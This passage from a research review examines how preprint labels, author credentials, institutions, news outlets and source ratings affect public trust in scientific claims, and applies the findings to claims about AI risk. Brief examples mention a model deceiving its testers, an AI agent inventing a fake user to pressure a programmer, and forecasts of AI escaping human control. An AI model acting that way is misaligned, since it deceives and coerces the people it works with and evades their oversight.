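| 4 | 113, Germany | Full explanation | 4.15 | 3.67 | 0.70 |
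| 5 | 727, US (all four groups) | "Not peer reviewed", no explanation | 4.65 | 4.42 | 0.21 |
| 5 | as above | Short explanation from the authors | 4.65 | 4.39 | 0.25 |
| 5 | as above | Short explanation, no source named | 4.65 | 4.31 | 0.33 |

The last column shows the gap between the averages divided by the typical spread of people's ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Each person in Study 3 gave both ratings, so its figure uses a different measure of spread and is not comparable with the others.

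The word "preprint" may slightly lower trust even without an explanation, although Wingen and colleagues conclude that people find preprints as credible as reviewed articles until someone explains the difference. Pooling Studies 1 and 2 gives a credibility gap between the two of about 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly zero to 0.30. In Study 5, simply stating that preprints are not peer reviewed lowered trust by 0.21, and adding an explanation did not lower it significantly further. The explanations did reduce agreement that the quality of the findings "has been strictly controlled", from an average of 4.27 out of 7 with the bare statement to about 3.8. They seem to have helped people understand that nobody had checked the findings, without making people believe the findings much less.

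The 1.63-point gap in Study 3 is more than three times the gap in Study 4. Participants in Study 3 had just read that peer review is the gold standard, and the wording of the two questions that followed made the expected answer nearly obvious. Reading about a single preprint in the news is more like the situation in Studies 4 and 5.

Even those results probably overstate a label's effect in ordinary life. The researchers excluded 37% of the people recruited on Mechanical Turk for Study 2 and 30% of those for Study 5 because they twice failed questions about what they had just read. They also moved a sixth study, which found no effect, to the supplement because many of its respondents seemed inattentive. These choices are reasonable for testing an explanation on people who have read it, but many news readers are inattentive too.

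The explanation also lowered trust more among people who said they knew how scientific publishing works. This may be why the effect was larger among German students than among American online workers. It also suggests that the label has the least effect on the readers who most need it, those who don't know how publishing works.

### What people think "preprint" means

The word "preprint" alone has a weak effect partly because few people know what it means. In *Public understanding of preprints*, Fleerackers, Ratcliff and colleagues (2024) asked what the word means in a scientific news article and collected 1,702 answers. About half came from US adults and half from students at one university, all of whom had just read a news story about COVID-19 research.

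The researchers scored the answers in two ways. The strict rule counted an answer as accurate if it said that the paper had not been peer reviewed, that it was publicly available, or that no journal had published it. The lenient rule also accepted answers that described the evidence as preliminary or uncertain. *Framing COVID-19 Preprint Research as Uncertain* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used the same categories on a separate sample. The figures in published summaries of this work differ widely depending on the sample and rule used.

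| Sample | Strict rule | Lenient rule |
|---|---|---|
| 415 US adults (Ratcliff and colleagues, 2023) | about 10% | about 25% |
| 855 US adults (Fleerackers and colleagues) | 10% | 17% |
| 834 students (Fleerackers and colleagues) | 28% | 43% |
| Those adults and students combined | 19% | 30% |

The 10% and 17% in some summaries are therefore for the general public under the two rules, while the 30% includes students and uses the lenient rule. When Fleerackers and Aguiar write that about one in four people could define the term, they mean the 2023 sample under the lenient rule. The combined figures don't represent the population well, because nearly half of the answers came from students with an average age of 19. The share of correct definitions is given as two in five in the abstract of the paper's preprint, *Public Understanding of Preprints*, and as one in five in the journal version.

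Most of the other answers were guesses from the parts of the word "preprint". People described a preprint as a preview like a film trailer, a news story that had not reached the news-stands, or a reprint, and a few suspected plagiarism. Some took it to mean that the information had been checked and confirmed, the opposite of what the label is meant to convey. One student trusted such an article more because "it has gone through multiple sets of eyes". Fleerackers and colleagues did not count how many people made this mistake.

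These figures may slightly understate how many people know what a preprint is. The question mentioned a news article, which may have led people to write about news, and the strict rule gave no credit for saying only that a preprint "hasn't been published yet". Reading a story that explained the term made students more likely to define it correctly, but made no difference for other adults.

Hilda Bastian, who has worked as an editor at several medical journals, blames the way scientists talk about peer review. In PLOS Blogs' *What's Wrong With How We Talk About Preprints?*, Bastian objects to calling reviewed papers "validated" or "confirmed", since only further studies can confirm a result. By that reasoning, Wingen's explanation, with its reference to a gold standard, may replace one misunderstanding with another. Bastian would rather have journalists vet a preprint before reporting it than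 add a caveat that few readers understand.

### The label and the tone of a story

A journalist can convey doubt by calling a paper a preprint or by hedging with words such as "may" and "could". In April 2021 Ratcliff and colleagues tested the two separately. They took a Scientific American report on whether people who get no side effects from a COVID-19 vaccine are still protected, and made four versions, one with a preprint label, one with hedging, one with both and one with neither. The label called the paper a preprint and briefly explained the term. The hedged versions used tentative verbs and included the scientists' admission that they did not know why people react differently to the vaccine.

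Hedging made the evidence seem less certain to the 415 US adults in the study. It also lowered their trust in the scientists and the article, and made them slightly less willing to be vaccinated, although every version included a scientist's assurance that a lack of side effects was no reason to worry. The drop in trust in the scientists came from the roughly 40% of participants least interested in hearing about uncertain science. The preprint label had no detectable effect on any of these measures, even among people who could define "preprint". But with this sample size, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.28 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed one as small as the 0.21 in Wingen's Study 5.

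Wicke, Ratcliff and colleagues (2025), in *Preprints in COVID-19 news coverage*, tested a more detailed label and milder hedging later in 2021. Their story, adapted from The Washington Post, was about mixing brands of booster vaccine, and the label added that outside experts had not yet evaluated the study and no journal had published it. Among 837 students, the label raised the perceived uncertainty of the science from 3.67 to 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Among 431 adults from the general public, the label did not raise it (3.59 without the label and 3.51 with it), but hedging with words like "may" and "could" raised it from 3.39 to 3.70.

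Neither the label nor the hedging changed average trust in the scientists or willingness to get a booster, in either group. The results may differ from those of April 2021 because the hedging was milder, or because most people had made up their minds about COVID-19 vaccines by late 2021. AI risk may be closer to the earlier situation, since many people have yet to form a firm opinion about it. If so, the wording of a story about a dangerous model could affect readers more than any label on the underlying paper.

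In *Using Preprint Sources in Science News* (Ratcliff, Fleerackers and colleagues, 2025), US adults read a report that described COVID-19 research either as a "preprint", in more or less detail, or simply as a "study". On average, disclosing the preprint status made no difference to how credible readers found the reporting or the scientists, but it raised the credibility of both among readers who noticed the disclosure.

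The second finding comes from a mediation analysis, which splits an effect into steps. The label makes people more aware that the story has disclosed something, and people with greater awareness trust the source more. Multiplying the two steps gives the indirect effect. Wicke and colleagues found the same pattern in their adult sample, where the label raised awareness by 0.36 points on a five-point scale. If each extra point of awareness went with 0.2 points more trust, the label would add only about 0.07 points of trust by this route, too little to show up in a comparison of group averages. Effects through other routes can also cancel this gain. Disclosure lowered credibility to the extent that it made the science seem uncertain, both among Republicans in the 2025 experiment and among Wicke's students.

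The evidence that readers reward candour is weaker than it looks, because the researchers randomised who saw the label but not who noticed it, and attentive people may differ from others in how much they trust science. The measure of noticing is also doubtful. When asked whether the article had disclosed that the study was an unreviewed preprint, the adults in Wicke's study whose story had no label still gave an average of 3.20 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. Some of them may agree with almost any favourable statement about an article, which would raise both their noticing and trust scores.

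In Wicke and colleagues' data, adults who reported noticing the disclosure tended to think the science was more certain (a correlation of −0.20 with uncertainty), while students who noticed it tended to think it was less certain (0.19). If some adults took "preprint" to mean "confirmed", that would explain the pattern, though nobody tested this directly. Readers may be right to trust a journalist more for being candid, but that candour doesn't show whether the finding is true.

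These experiments are fairly reassuring for journalists who worry that disclosing a study's preprint status will reduce their audience's trust, but many don't disclose it. The Journalist's Resource's *News media outlets vary widely in how they cover preprint studies* describes research that found only a little over half of online stories about COVID-19 preprints signalled that the work was a preprint or otherwise unverified. In the South African coverage examined in *Reporting preprints in the media during the COVID-19 pandemic*, 59% of cases had no caveat, and another 24% used the term "preprint" or mentioned the lack of review without explaining what that meant.

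### A checklist for readers

Instead of labelling preprints, researchers can teach people to evaluate them. Turoman, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Using an expert survey and user feedback to construct PRECHECK*, designed a checklist for people with some scientific education but no expertise in the subject, such as psychology students and science journalists. It has four items:

1. The paper states its research question.
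2. It names the type of study.
3. It mentions a study plan, shared data and materials, ethics approval and conflicts of interest.
4. It discusses its limitations.

Each item has boxes to tick, and most also have deeper questions, such as whether the participants represent the people the study is about and whether there was a control group.

The team tried the checklist on six COVID-19 preprints, three from a list of milestones in pandemic research and three that their authors or servers later retracted. The tick-boxes hardly separated the two sets in the final round, since even a bad paper usually states a research question, but the deeper questions separated them much better. However, six papers are far too few for statistics, the two people who applied the final draft of the checklist belonged to the team, and the paper does not mention hiding from them which preprints had been retracted.

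The team then used PRECHECK in workshops with students and journalists. In the student workshops, half the class spent 15 to 20 minutes on a strong preprint and the other half on a retracted one, and their answers seemed broadly similar to the team's own. The team did not record the answers for analysis or compare them with answers from people without the checklist. Turoman and colleagues acknowledge this and say PRECHECK still needs formal validation. Its aim is still the right one, because a reader who used it well would trust some preprints more and others less.

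PRECHECK would need changes before being used on AI research. It works best for studies of human subjects, and its authors warn against using it for computer simulations. The questions about shared data, conflicts of interest and limitations also apply to an experiment on a language model, but those about ethics approval and blinding often don't. An AI developer could also satisfy the tick-boxes easily. A paper gets credit for sharing data and materials even if it only gives a reason for not sharing them, so a company that withheld a dangerous model on security grounds would pass.

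### Putting the label on AI research

None of the label experiments shows that readers became better at judging findings. Wingen's could have come close, because a 2018 project led by the economist Colin Camerer had already repeated an experiment from each of the five papers behind the findings. Three of the results held up and two did not. But Wingen and colleagues averaged each person's five ratings, so their published results do not show whether the explanation lowered trust more in the two findings that did not hold up. Someone could check this in the public data, though there is no obvious reason to expect a larger drop for those two, since everyone in a group saw the same label on all five.

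In AI this problem would be worse, because both good and bad papers usually appear first as preprints. Owain Evans and colleagues posted their work on emergent misalignment as a preprint in February 2025. Other teams reproduced the effect, and Nature published a version of the paper in January 2026. In May 2025, MIT disowned another arXiv preprint, on AI and scientific discovery, saying it had no confidence in the data. A "not peer reviewed" label would have been accurate for both preprints when they appeared.

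If every new AI paper carries the label, its likelihood ratio is one, so it should not change anyone's confidence in one paper relative to another. Wingen's Study 5 suggests that it would probably still lower credibility ratings by about a quarter to a third of a point on a seven-point scale, for sound and unsound papers alike, as with the general warning about hype in the earlier example.

A preprint label could also be wrong. Of the 303 manuscripts Wingen and colleagues collected for their survey of preprints, 63 were accepted versions of articles that had already passed peer review. AI researchers often leave a paper on arXiv after a conference has accepted it, so a label based only on where the paper is hosted would mark some reviewed papers as unreviewed.

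A bigger problem is that preprints are only one way AI risk claims reach the public. Suppose a preprint reports that a model deceived its testers, while the developer's website says the model is safe. Nobody has peer reviewed either claim, but only the preprint carries a label saying so, and a reader might easily conclude that the developer's claim is more reliable. Wingen and colleagues asked what a similar label would do for blogs and podcasts, but did not test it. They also suspect that people who distrust established science might trust a paper more for bypassing it, and distrust of AI companies and universities could have the same effect.

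Labels with more specific information look more promising. Soderberg, Errington and Nosek (2020), in *Credibility of preprints*, asked 3,759 researchers how they judge a preprint. Respondents rated open data and materials and independent verification of the authors' claims as highly important, and information about the authors as less important. A label stating that a second team had reproduced an AI experiment, or had tried and failed, would distinguish between unreviewed papers. Lay readers might also find it easier to understand than "preprint", although that needs testing. A forecast that AI will escape human control within three years could not carry such a label, because there is nothing yet to reproduce.

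## Experiments on credentials, institutions, news outlets and source ratings

Readers see preprint labels less often than they learn who is making a claim, where that person works and which outlet carries the story. Experiments have varied each of these details while keeping the claim the same. Most used subjects other than AI, such as flood defences, sunscreen and political headlines.

### Scientists, gurus and newcomers

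*The Einstein effect provides global evidence for scientific source credibility effects* (Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers asked 10,195 people in 24 countries to rate two short, meaningless passages from an online generator of New Age jargon. Each person read one passage as the words of a scientist and the other as the words of a spiritual guru. The researchers varied which passage went with which speaker, so that neither always had the better one. The scientist, an authority on particle physics, wore a suit and appeared in front of a blackboard covered in equations, while the guru wore robes and appeared in front of a purple galaxy.

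On a seven-point scale, people rated the scientist's nonsense 0.70 points (0.41 standard deviations) more credible than the guru's. The scientist was rated higher in every country, with the smallest gaps in Japan, China and India. The researchers had expected no overall difference, because they thought religious people would prefer the guru. The gap was smaller among religious people, but they also tended to favour the scientist. The overall gap was slightly larger, at 0.83 points, when comparing only the first passage each person read, before they knew there would be a second speaker.

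Hoogeveen and colleagues call this the Einstein effect, after the way people accept that E = mc² without understanding it. They report that 76% of people rated the scientist's passage at or above the midpoint of the scale, compared with 55% for the guru's. The most common answer was the midpoint, which many people may have chosen to say they couldn't tell, so the 76% figure doesn't show that three-quarters were fooled.

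The experiment also had no version without a speaker, so it can't show how much of the gap came from trust in the scientist and how much from distrust of the guru. Distrust may matter more than the name "Einstein effect" suggests, since ratings of the guru varied more with people's religiosity. But in another experiment that Hoogeveen and colleagues cite, people found nonsense more profound when it was attributed to Aristotle or the Dalai Lama than when it had no name attached.

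Ulsperger, Pfannenschwarz and colleagues (2026), in *Authors' academic but not personal expertise or gender affect message credibility*, tested a contrast closer to what a news reader meets than scientist versus guru. In their first experiment, 203 people from a German university's mailing list read the same text on preparing for natural disasters. Some learned that the author had a long academic career and advised internationally on the subject. Others learned that the author had no academic background and had become interested after a flood in their home town. The text scored 4.85 out of 7 for credibility when attributed to the academic and 4.47 when attributed to the other author.

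The team then repeated the experiment with 182 people from an online job platform, who were older on average and had more varied education. This time the author made no detectable difference to how credible readers found the text. They had noticed the author descriptions, since they rated the academic's expertise at 6.13 out of 7 and the other author's at 3.71.

Ulsperger and colleagues suspected a flaw in the descriptions, because some readers may count living through a flood as expertise. They varied academic and personal experience separately in a third experiment with 206 people. An academic career raised the text's credibility by about half a point, but first-hand experience of a major flood, along with practical work on flood prevention, did not raise it.

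Their explanation is reasonable but incomplete, because the same descriptions produced an effect in the first experiment. It also requires that academic titles impress students more than other people. Chance is a simpler explanation. If the true effect is as large as the first experiment suggested, a repeat with 182 people would fail to detect it about two times in five.

The text, which the researchers generated with ChatGPT, said that nature-based measures alone were enough to prevent natural disasters. That is a considerable overstatement, but an academic credential made people believe it more in two of the three experiments.

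### Rank, employer and field

When two experts disagree in public, a reader may know little about them beyond their titles and employers. In a German experiment, 144 people, nearly all of them students, read two opposing claims about whether nanoparticles in sunscreen can pass through the skin. One claim always came from a university professor with ten years' experience. The other came from a similar university professor, a professor at a company, a junior scientist with one year's experience, or a junior scientist at a company. The researchers varied which scientist made which claim.

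People agreed more with the university professor when the opponent was junior or worked for a company, by about 0.6 points on a seven-point scale in each case. Both results were barely statistically significant, and Eva Thomm and Rainer Bromme had earlier found no effect on agreement in a similar experiment. People also spent less time reading when the scientists differed in rank or employer, perhaps because they felt they could decide who was right from the labels alone.

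Readers face a similar situation when an academic and a company researcher disagree about whether an AI model is safe. The sunscreen experiment can't show whether readers discounted only the claims that served a company's interests, because the researchers averaged the results for all the company scientists. Half of those scientists said that the particles could get through the skin, which would likely go against the interests of a company selling them.

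An expert's field had a more consistent effect in the three experiments in *The impacts of expertise, conflict, and scientific literacy on trust and belief* (van Antwerpen, Green and colleagues, 2025). The participants were 105 Australian psychology students, 110 people of 22 nationalities and 105 other Australians. Each person read 16 short news items with real headlines from Nature and Science. In every item, a scientist made a claim and a critic with the same title called the findings debatable. The critic worked in either the relevant field or a different one, and some critics had a vested interest, such as a job with a maker of weight-loss pills.

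People believed the original claim more when the critic came from outside the relevant field. On a scale from 0 to 10, the difference was 0.65 points among the students, 0.30 in the international group and 0.46 among the other Australians. Readers were therefore somewhat wary of epistemic trespassing, even by a professor. But the critic's field affected trust in the original scientist mainly among readers who did well on a test of scientific knowledge or reasoning. The people who probably most needed the signal were therefore the least affected by it, as with the explanation of peer review.

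Vested interests had less influence. They affected belief in the claim only among the students, by 0.39 points. The other Australians trusted a critic with a vested interest less than one without (3.96 out of 10, compared with 4.95), but this did not make them believe the original claim any more. Some may have missed the vested interest, since on average they judged correctly whether the critic had one in 12 of the 16 items, compared with 14 for whether the critic had suitable expertise.

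Trust in a speaker can also differ from belief in what the speaker says when only one person is talking. Researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, tracked people's eyes as they read a blog post about vaccination. According to the university's Reynolds School of Journalism, the author's credentials affected trust in the author, but looking at the credentials for longer did not directly make the post seem more credible. An experiment that measures only trust in a scientist may therefore overstate how much a credential changes beliefs.

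Readers also judge scientists on things unrelated to their expertise. In an experiment, 3,700 people in the United States rated invented profiles of academics who posted about politics online. They found the politically neutral academics most credible. The stronger an academic's political posts, whether left or right, the less credible people found both the academic and the research. AI researchers who campaign for or against regulation could lose credibility in a similar way if the issue becomes partisan.

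### Universities, funding and citation counts

Reporters often name a scientist's university, and sometimes the size of the grant. Two surveys of Russian university students tested whether these details make a finding seem more plausible. The students read three-sentence summaries of real studies from Science and Nature, all outside their own subjects, and rated the results from 0 to 10.

In the first survey, 429 students read summaries of a sociology study and a neuroscience study, each shown once with the name of a university from the top tenth of a world ranking and once without. Depending on the group, the summaries mentioned a $500,000 grant, a $100,000 grant or no grant. Neither the university's name nor the grant made a detectable difference.

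In the second survey, the researchers widened the contrasts. The 344 students read about five studies from a top-ranked university, a university in the sixth decile of the ranking, or no named university. The grants were now $950,000 and $50,000. Again, neither the university nor the grant size had a detectable effect.

In a separate test, 91 students rated the higher-ranked universities as significantly more prestigious, so students recognized the difference in prestige but did not treat it as a reason to believe a result. The first survey is stronger evidence for this than the second, because each student rated the same finding with and without the university's name. In the second survey, each student saw only one level of prestige, and that design could easily have missed a small effect.

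The field of research made a large difference. Students rated the neuroscience finding as more plausible than the sociology one, by about 0.6 points in the first survey and 1.5 in the second. The genetics finding scored more than three points below the physiology one. But the researchers used only one study from each field, so the students may have been reacting to the particular findings.

If other lay readers are like these students, they will care little whether a paper on AI risk comes from a famous or an obscure university, though journalists deciding whether to report it may care.

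People who look up the research itself may get their first clue to its quality from an entry in a reference list. In *Starstruck by journal prestige and citation counts*, Eika and Sandnes (2022) showed 148 technology students in Oslo pairs of contradictory invented claims, each with an invented reference, and asked which they trusted more. In one pair, Chen (1968) reported that a treatment did not slow cancer and Wang (2018) reported that it was very effective. Both papers had 23 citations, so only the date differed.

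Citation counts influenced the students most, followed by publication date, and the students preferred newer papers. Undergraduates also favoured papers with several authors. The students cared little whether the authors' names or the publication suggested a rich or poor country, and showed no preference for journals over conferences.

Eika and Sandnes did not test journal prestige, although their paper's title suggests they did. They left out impact factors, which measure how often other papers cite a journal's articles, because they assumed that most untrained readers would not know about them. Their closest comparisons were between journals and conferences, and between publications from richer and poorer countries. Their results therefore can't show whether the name Nature sways lay readers.

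The survey probably exaggerates the influence of citation counts and dates, because the students compared two references that differed in only one respect and had no other information. Side-by-side comparison also produced the largest gap in the experiments on preprint labels. When asked directly what they would rely on, the students gave publication type the same weight as citation counts and dates, although it had not affected their choices between claims.

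Citation counts are a poor guide to new AI risk claims. A preprint from last week has hardly any citations, however good it is, and a bad paper can collect hundreds from researchers criticising it. The students' preference for recent work partly conflicts with their preference for highly cited work, since older papers have had longer to collect citations. Because AI models change so quickly, a paper's date is probably more useful than its citation count, at least for judging claims about what current models do.

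### Mastheads and publisher logos

Lay readers are more likely to come across AI research in the news than in a list of references. *Summary* (2016), by the psychologist Jenna Reinen, describes a test of how an outlet's name affects readers, published by Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press. In the test, 267 Americans read the same article in the design of The New Yorker, the website BuzzFeed or an invented publication called The Review.

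People who saw the New Yorker version trusted the article slightly more than those who saw the BuzzFeed version, by about 0.27 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.037 on a one-tailed test, which looks for a difference only in the predicted direction. A two-tailed test would have given about 0.075, above the usual threshold of 0.05. Trust in The Review, a magazine that nobody had heard of, fell between the other two and did not differ significantly from either.

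Participants had much more than the publisher's name on which to judge the article. The task took 40 to 90 minutes, and the researchers excluded anyone who correctly answered fewer than five of eight questions about the article. Someone scrolling past a headline has much less information and might rely more on the publisher.

Dias, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested whether showing a headline's publisher helps people tell true headlines from false ones in *Emphasizing publishers does not effectively reduce susceptibility to misinformation on social media*. They showed 562 Americans 12 true and 12 false political headlines, laid out as Facebook posts. One group saw no publisher, another saw the publisher's web address in small grey type, and a third also saw a large banner with its logo. Seeing the publisher made people no better at telling true from false. A second experiment with 1,845 people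 compared the grey type with the logo and again found no difference.

The reason seems to be that a publisher's name usually confirms what the headline already suggests. Dias and colleagues asked some people how much they trusted various publishers, and asked others how accurate the headlines seemed with no publisher shown. People tended to distrust publishers whose headlines seemed false to the other group. The correlation between trust and perceived accuracy was 0.73 for the original 24 headlines. For 600 headlines from 60 sites, it was 0.53 in one sample and 0.43 in another.

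In a final experiment with 2,007 people, naming the publisher mattered only when a headline's plausibility conflicted with people's trust in the site. It made plausible headlines from distrusted sites seem less accurate and implausible headlines from trusted sites seem more accurate.

Dias and colleagues then fact-checked the 120 headlines from distrusted sites that people had found plausible. They judged 65 entirely true and 34 at least partly false, and could not settle the other 21. They concluded that drawing attention to publishers could backfire, because it would reduce belief in more true headlines than false ones.

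That conclusion goes a little too far. Of the 99 headlines from distrusted sites whose accuracy Dias and colleagues could determine, about 66% were true. They didn't check headlines from trusted publishers, but suppose that 90% of equally plausible ones were true. A reader should then be less confident in a headline from a distrusted site than in one from a trusted site, but would be wrong to reject it outright, because it is still more likely to be true than false.

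Conflicts between the two clues may be more common in news about AI risk, because most people have a much weaker sense of what an AI agent might do than of what a politician might do. A report that an agent invented a fake user to pressure a programmer could sound absurd and still be accurate. If the results for political headlines carry over, a trusted newspaper's name would make such a report more believable, whether or not the newspaper had got the story right.

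### Ratings and lateral reading

People can only use a publisher's name to judge a claim if they know something about the publisher. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tries to supply that knowledge with a browser extension that puts a green shield beside links to sites it considers reliable and a red one beside links to those it doesn't. This is close to the kind of improved signal that Levy proposed.

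Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension in everyday use. In May and June 2020, they offered a random half of their US participants an incentive to install it. Nearly all of that group installed it, and 80% still had it running at the end of the trial. Both surveys were completed by 3,337 people, and 968 let the researchers see which websites they visited.

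After about three weeks, the shields had not detectably changed the quality of the news people read or their trust in the media, nor had they reduced belief in popular false stories about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The trial was large enough to detect average effects of less than a tenth of a standard deviation, so this is good evidence that the shields did very little for most people.

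Most people had little to gain from the source ratings. Before the trial, more than 65% of those who shared their browsing data had not visited a single unreliable news site in two to three weeks. The news people read already had an average reliability score of 87.6 out of 100. In the tenth of participants with the least reliable news, the score rose by 5.4% during the trial and by 8.6% in the two weeks after free access to the extension ended. Aslett and colleagues looked at this group only after finding no overall effect, and the group had fewer than 100 people, so the result needs to be replicated.

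A news site's rating can't settle whether an AI risk claim is sound. For example, a green shield beside a newspaper's report of Christiano's 50/50 forecast would be a reason to believe that he made the forecast, but not that he is right.

Another approach is to teach people to investigate sources themselves. Lateral reading means leaving a page to see what others say about its source before spending time on the page itself. Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew identified the habit by watching professional fact-checkers. Eika and Sandnes recount that the fact-checkers left an unfamiliar site after a glance, while less expert readers stayed and let official-looking logos and domain names mislead them.

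Wineburg and colleagues published a classroom trial in 2022. High-school teachers in a US school district gave 271 students six lessons on lateral reading, and these students improved more at judging online sources than 228 students in ordinary classes. The researchers matched the classes instead of assigning them at random, so differences between the teachers may explain part of the improvement.

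In the same year, Folco Panizza and colleagues reported online experiments with 5,387 people, who judged whether social media posts about science were valid. A pop-up that recommended lateral reading made people more accurate when they did not know the source. Paying people for correct answers improved accuracy more generally, which suggests that many readers can check a source but don't usually bother.

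In later experiments, published in Nature in 2024, three of the researchers behind the NewsGuard trial encouraged people to search online for information about recent news articles. Searching made people more likely to believe the false articles, especially when the search engine returned low-quality sites.

For AI risk claims, lateral reading works best on questions about the source. In a few minutes, a reader can find out who runs an unfamiliar institute, who funds it and whether it has answered its critics. Searching for a startling forecast is less useful, because the results may all be articles that repeat the same lecture.

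### Do broad categories matter more than rank?

These results may mean that broad categories such as "scientist" affect trust more consistently than fine distinctions of rank. The table shows each gap in standard deviations, some calculated from the published test statistics. The researchers measured different things in different ways, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Contrast | People | Gap in credibility, belief or agreement |
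|---|---|---|
| Scientist or spiritual guru | 10,195 | 0.41 |
| Academic or non-academic author (three experiments) | 203, 182, 206 | 0.33, under 0.1, about 0.4 |
| Critic from the wrong field or the right one (three experiments) | 105, 110, 105 | 0.32, 0.14, 0.24 |
| Critic with a vested interest or without (three experiments) | 105, 110, 105 | 0.21, none detected, none detected |
| University professor or junior scientist | 144 | about 0.4 |
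| University or company scientist | 144 | about 0.4 |
| Prestigious university or not (two surveys) | 429, 344 | none detected |
| The New Yorker or BuzzFeed | 267 | 0.27 |

The evidence only partly fits the pattern. University prestige had no detectable effect, as predicted, but a professor's advantage over a junior scientist was about as large as a scientist's advantage over a guru. The professor's advantage is the less reliable result, because it was barely significant and did not appear in Thomm and Bromme's experiment, while the scientist's advantage over the guru appeared in 24 countries.

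The critic's field is a clearer exception. The difference between professors in two different sciences is fairly subtle, but it affected belief in all three samples. Perhaps readers ask whether a person is likely to know about the subject, and ignore anything that doesn't help answer that. A microbiologist may well know little about birds. A sociologist at a middling university presumably knows about sociology, which would explain why the Russian students recognised prestige but gave it no weight.

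This is still a guess, because the broad contrasts were also more extreme in other ways. Hoogeveen and colleagues changed the photograph, name and background as well as the profession, while the Russian researchers changed only a few words. A proper test would vary both kinds of signal in one experiment, for example by attributing the same claim to a scientist or a campaigner, at a famous university or an obscure one.

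If the pattern holds for AI, it will not help readers much with the most important disputes. Hinton and LeCun, for instance, disagree about AI risk but belong to the same category and field. Readers may also trust "an AI researcher" about equally whether that person has led the field for decades or finished a doctorate last year.

### Influence and discernment

Most of these experiments could not show whether a signal brought belief closer to the truth, because each used only one kind of claim. People relied on expertise in both Hoogeveen's and Van Antwerpen's experiments, but whether that helped them depended on the material the researchers chose. Hoogeveen's passages were all meaningless, so any extra belief in the scientist's words was a mistake. Van Antwerpen's headlines all came from leading journals, so people who discounted critics from the wrong field probably ended up nearer the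 truth.

Dias and colleagues tested both true and false claims and found that showing the publisher did not help readers tell them apart. Lateral reading has the best results so far, at least for unfamiliar sources. That may be because it gives readers new information about the source, whereas a logo adds little to what they already suspect.

Larger samples would not remove another limitation of the experiments on credentials. When researchers attach credentials to claims at random, a professor's name is as likely to accompany an unsound claim as a sound one. The name is therefore no evidence of whether a claim is sound, and the best-calibrated participant would ignore it. Outside the laboratory, professors may well be right more often than newcomers about their own subjects, and a reader who trusts them more may be better off. To find out, researchers would have to leave claims with their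 real authors, as Dias and colleagues left headlines with their real publishers. For AI, they could ask people to judge experimental results that other teams have since tried to reproduce, showing the real authors' names to only half of the participants.

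## Studies of how talks, articles and expert forecasts change views on AI risk

Researchers have attributed the same claim about flood defences or sunscreen to different sources, but they have seldom done this with claims about AI. More often, they give people an article, an argument or a talk about AI and measure how much their answers change. An experiment on AI's electricity use comes closest to isolating the effect of the source.

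### The same findings from scientists or the news

For *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta randomly assigned 2,142 Americans to five groups. Two groups read that AI could cut energy use in US buildings by about 8% by 2050, and by 40% if combined with efficiency policies and low-carbon power. Two others read that adding AI to every Google search would use as much electricity as Ireland does. In each pair, one group's text credited scientists and the other's credited a news article. The fifth group read nothing.

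Everyone then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5, and the table shows how far the other groups' averages were from that.

| Text | Credited to scientists | Credited to a news article |
|---|---|---|
| Good news | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Bad news | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Switching from bad news to good moved the average by about 50 points, while switching the source moved it by at most two. The researchers measured 14 outcomes, including support for regulation and interest in smart appliances. The source made a significant difference to only one, interest in AI-enabled fridges, which was slightly higher when the good news came from scientists. With 14 outcomes and two kinds of news, one or two such results would be expected by chance alone.

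Among these participants, the group that read nothing rated its trust in information from scientists at 74 out of 100 and its trust in the news media at 47. As with van Antwerpen's critics, people can trust one source much more than another without believing its claims more.

The contrast was weak, however. The news version described the same research in almost the same words, so readers could easily guess that scientists had produced the figures. Naming an AI company or an unknown blogger as the source would have been a harder test. The researchers also designed the experiment to detect differences of about 0.2 standard deviations, roughly 11 points on this scale, and several source effects in other fields are not much larger. Both texts were full of concrete numbers. A forecast of AI takeover gives readers much less concrete information, which might make the source matter more.

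Both texts came from real published research, so an editor who reports only one of the two studies can change readers' views substantially without printing anything false. In this experiment, the choice of study had a far larger effect than whether the text named scientists or the news. People who read the bad news about AI's electricity use also became about 10 points more pessimistic about its effect on humanity, whereas the good news about buildings did not make people more hopeful in general.

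### Experts who predict 2026, 2030 or 2060

UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang varied what experts predicted without naming the experts. The experiment covered 2,440 US adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to threaten a wide range of jobs, from software engineering to nursing, by 2026, 2030 or 2060. A control group read no date.

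The dates had little effect on when people expected job losses, or on how much they supported retraining programmes or a universal basic income. The results on worry are harder to interpret, because UC Merced reports both that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs and that only the 2060 date raised worry significantly. Menon and Zhang suggest that 2060 may have seemed more credible than a claim of imminent upheaval. If so, readers were judging the experts partly by their predictions, which is the second kind of check in Sperber's account of epistemic vigilance.

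All three forecasts came from experts, so the experiment can't show whether the same dates would have had less effect coming from a journalist or a campaigner. It does show that attributing a startling forecast to "experts" is not enough to make people adopt it. That may be reasonable, since readers can't tell who the experts are or how many of their colleagues disagree. Most nurses, teachers and software engineers still had jobs in late 2026, so people who ignored the earliest date look sensible in hindsight.

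Job losses are also easier for lay people to judge than extinction. Most adults know their own work well enough to form a view of whether a machine could do it, so an expert is less able to persuade them.

### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Soares argued for 13 minutes that sufficiently advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then led a 35-minute conversation and raised objections, for example that language models learn from human writing and so may grasp human values better than earlier kinds of AI. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

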